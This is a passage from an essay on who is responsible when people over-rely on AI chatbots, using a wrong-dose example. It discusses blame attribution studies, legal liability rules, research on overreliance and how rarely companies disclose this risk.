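*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) similarly argues that when many people contribute to a harm and nobody can work out who was to blame, victims bear the loss as if it were bad luck. Strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault, would move that loss to those best placed to prevent the harm. This seems well suited to a wrong dose that passes from an AI laboratory through a pharmacy chain to a parent, although it would not determine who should do the research.

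### Cause, blame and research

Arguments about the boundary often conflate three questions: what caused the harm, who is to blame for it and who should study it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) analyse statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and find that they can differ in who A is, what "responsible" means and which part of the event O refers to. The chatbot can be causally responsible for the false number without being legally responsible for the child's injury.

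A harm can have many causes, as the doubled dose does. Blame also requires, among other things, a judgment about what each person could reasonably have done instead. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) includes this judgment in a formal measure that compares an action with an alternative and reduces the blame according to the expected burden of each. By that reasoning, a father who skips a ten-second check has a weaker excuse than one who would have needed to drive to an all-night pharmacy, even if both children receive the same dose.

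Blame also depends partly on luck. In an experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants read about a hospital that used an AI system to assess emergency patients. They blamed the hospital more if the patient died, but the outcome made no significant difference to what they thought the hospital, the developer or the system was obliged to do. If the father's child had slept off the overdose, people would probably have blamed everyone less, but the wrong answer would have needed the same correction.

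The law can also shift blame, because a chatbot can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in invented cases, including one about a weight-loss plan. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system, and 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked participants to divide it again.

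In between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers, depending on the calculation method, some of the blame then moved from the AI system to the victim or to the user who had relied on it. That range is too wide to give a reliable rate, and people answering an online survey don't deliberate as a jury does. But the direction of the shift matters because it resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

Shifting blame away from the company can reduce what a victim recovers. Some American states still follow contributory negligence, under which a victim who bears even 1% of the fault for a $100,000 injury receives nothing. Under the more common comparative rule, the same victim could receive $99,000. In the father's case the child is the victim, so neither rule would reduce her compensation. But where each defendant pays only its own share, any blame shifted from the chatbot to her father reduces what she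 can collect from the company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest an exception that would let victims recover the full amount from anyone who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care.

Who should study a failure does not depend on what caused it or who is to blame. Doctors study lung cancer in people who chose to smoke, because research may help the next patient. Someone who blames the father entirely can still want AI researchers to find out why parents believe chatbots. Conversely, if a pharmacy chain switches off a reminder it knows is effective, the chain deserves most of the blame, but there may be nothing left to research because it only has to switch the reminder back on.

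### Who studies overreliance now

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing overreliance should become central to research on language models. The group includes people from OpenAI, Apple, the UK AI Security Institute and universities, so the proposal already has supporters in organisations that work on AI safety.

One argument concerns harm that develops slowly. Someone who repeatedly lets a chatbot do their thinking may lose the skill to do it alone. Calculators, by this argument, have probably made people slower at mental arithmetic without doing much damage, because they are reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Chatbots are less reliable, and the skills at risk include the critical reasoning people need to catch a chatbot's errors.

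One of the three tensions they discuss is the shortage of evidence, since most known harms are isolated cases. They reply that researchers lack good methods for measuring overreliance on language models, and that waiting for clear evidence would be dangerous when harm such as lost skill takes years to appear. This is only partly convincing, because anyone could make the same argument about a problem that turned out to be small. Experiments with planted errors are better evidence. In these, radiologists followed false suggestions and programmers approved dangerous commands, which shows that overreliance can be common, but not how much harm it causes in ordinary use.

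It is unclear whether better AI will end overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that rarer errors are harder to spot, and that people will still have to oversee capable systems for legal and social reasons. A reviewer who approves everything would meet such a requirement only on paper. But the recent fall in court cases with invented citations suggests that better models can reduce some forms of overreliance.

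The remaining disagreement is about technical versus social remedies. Some people think the real causes lie in institutions, so better models and interfaces will achieve little. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that regulation and education are necessary but argue that both need technical work. Article 14 of the EU AI Act supports their argument. It names automation bias, but a regulator who can't measure that bias will struggle to show that a provider has done too little about it.

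Their proposals for measurement are less settled. For questions without a right answer, such as whether to leave a job, they suggest judging reliance by its outcome, perhaps weeks later. Someone who relied on the chatbot and did not get the result they wanted would count as having overrelied. This makes research on personal advice possible, but it also means that luck can affect whether reliance counts as appropriate. A father who gave his child a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice would appear to have relied appropriately if the child recovered overnight. For medicine, the older method of checking whether people accept planted errors is safer.

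Large companies rarely mention the subject in public. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They used a language model to find statements that acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT repository, and people checked the results. Only 6% of the top 100 acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use. The estimate for the top 1,000 was 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 5.5%.

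By comparison, 35% of the top 100 companies acknowledged the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Some of those statements concern attacks on the company itself, which investors would want to know about. A customer who believes an AI's wrong answer may cost the company much less. Saeri and colleagues think this helps explain why companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to others.

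Three of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 (23%) mentioned overreliance, compared with 6% of the 96 companies that deployed AI. Experts had rated the two groups almost equally responsible for addressing it, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies mentioned it, although experts considered their sector extremely vulnerable.

A few companies gave specific examples of problems with how people use or supervise AI. Microsoft warns about overreliance in its documentation for one of its Copilot products, giving the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output. Palantir wrote that people who supervise autonomous vehicles can make an emergency worse because they can't be ready to step in after a long period of inactivity.

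These figures measure what companies publish, and a company may work on overreliance without writing about it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. Companies that acknowledge a risk may not be doing anything about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks, but they seldom said which risk it was for. A hospital would usually have to ask a supplier whether it had tested how often nurses accept wrong doses.
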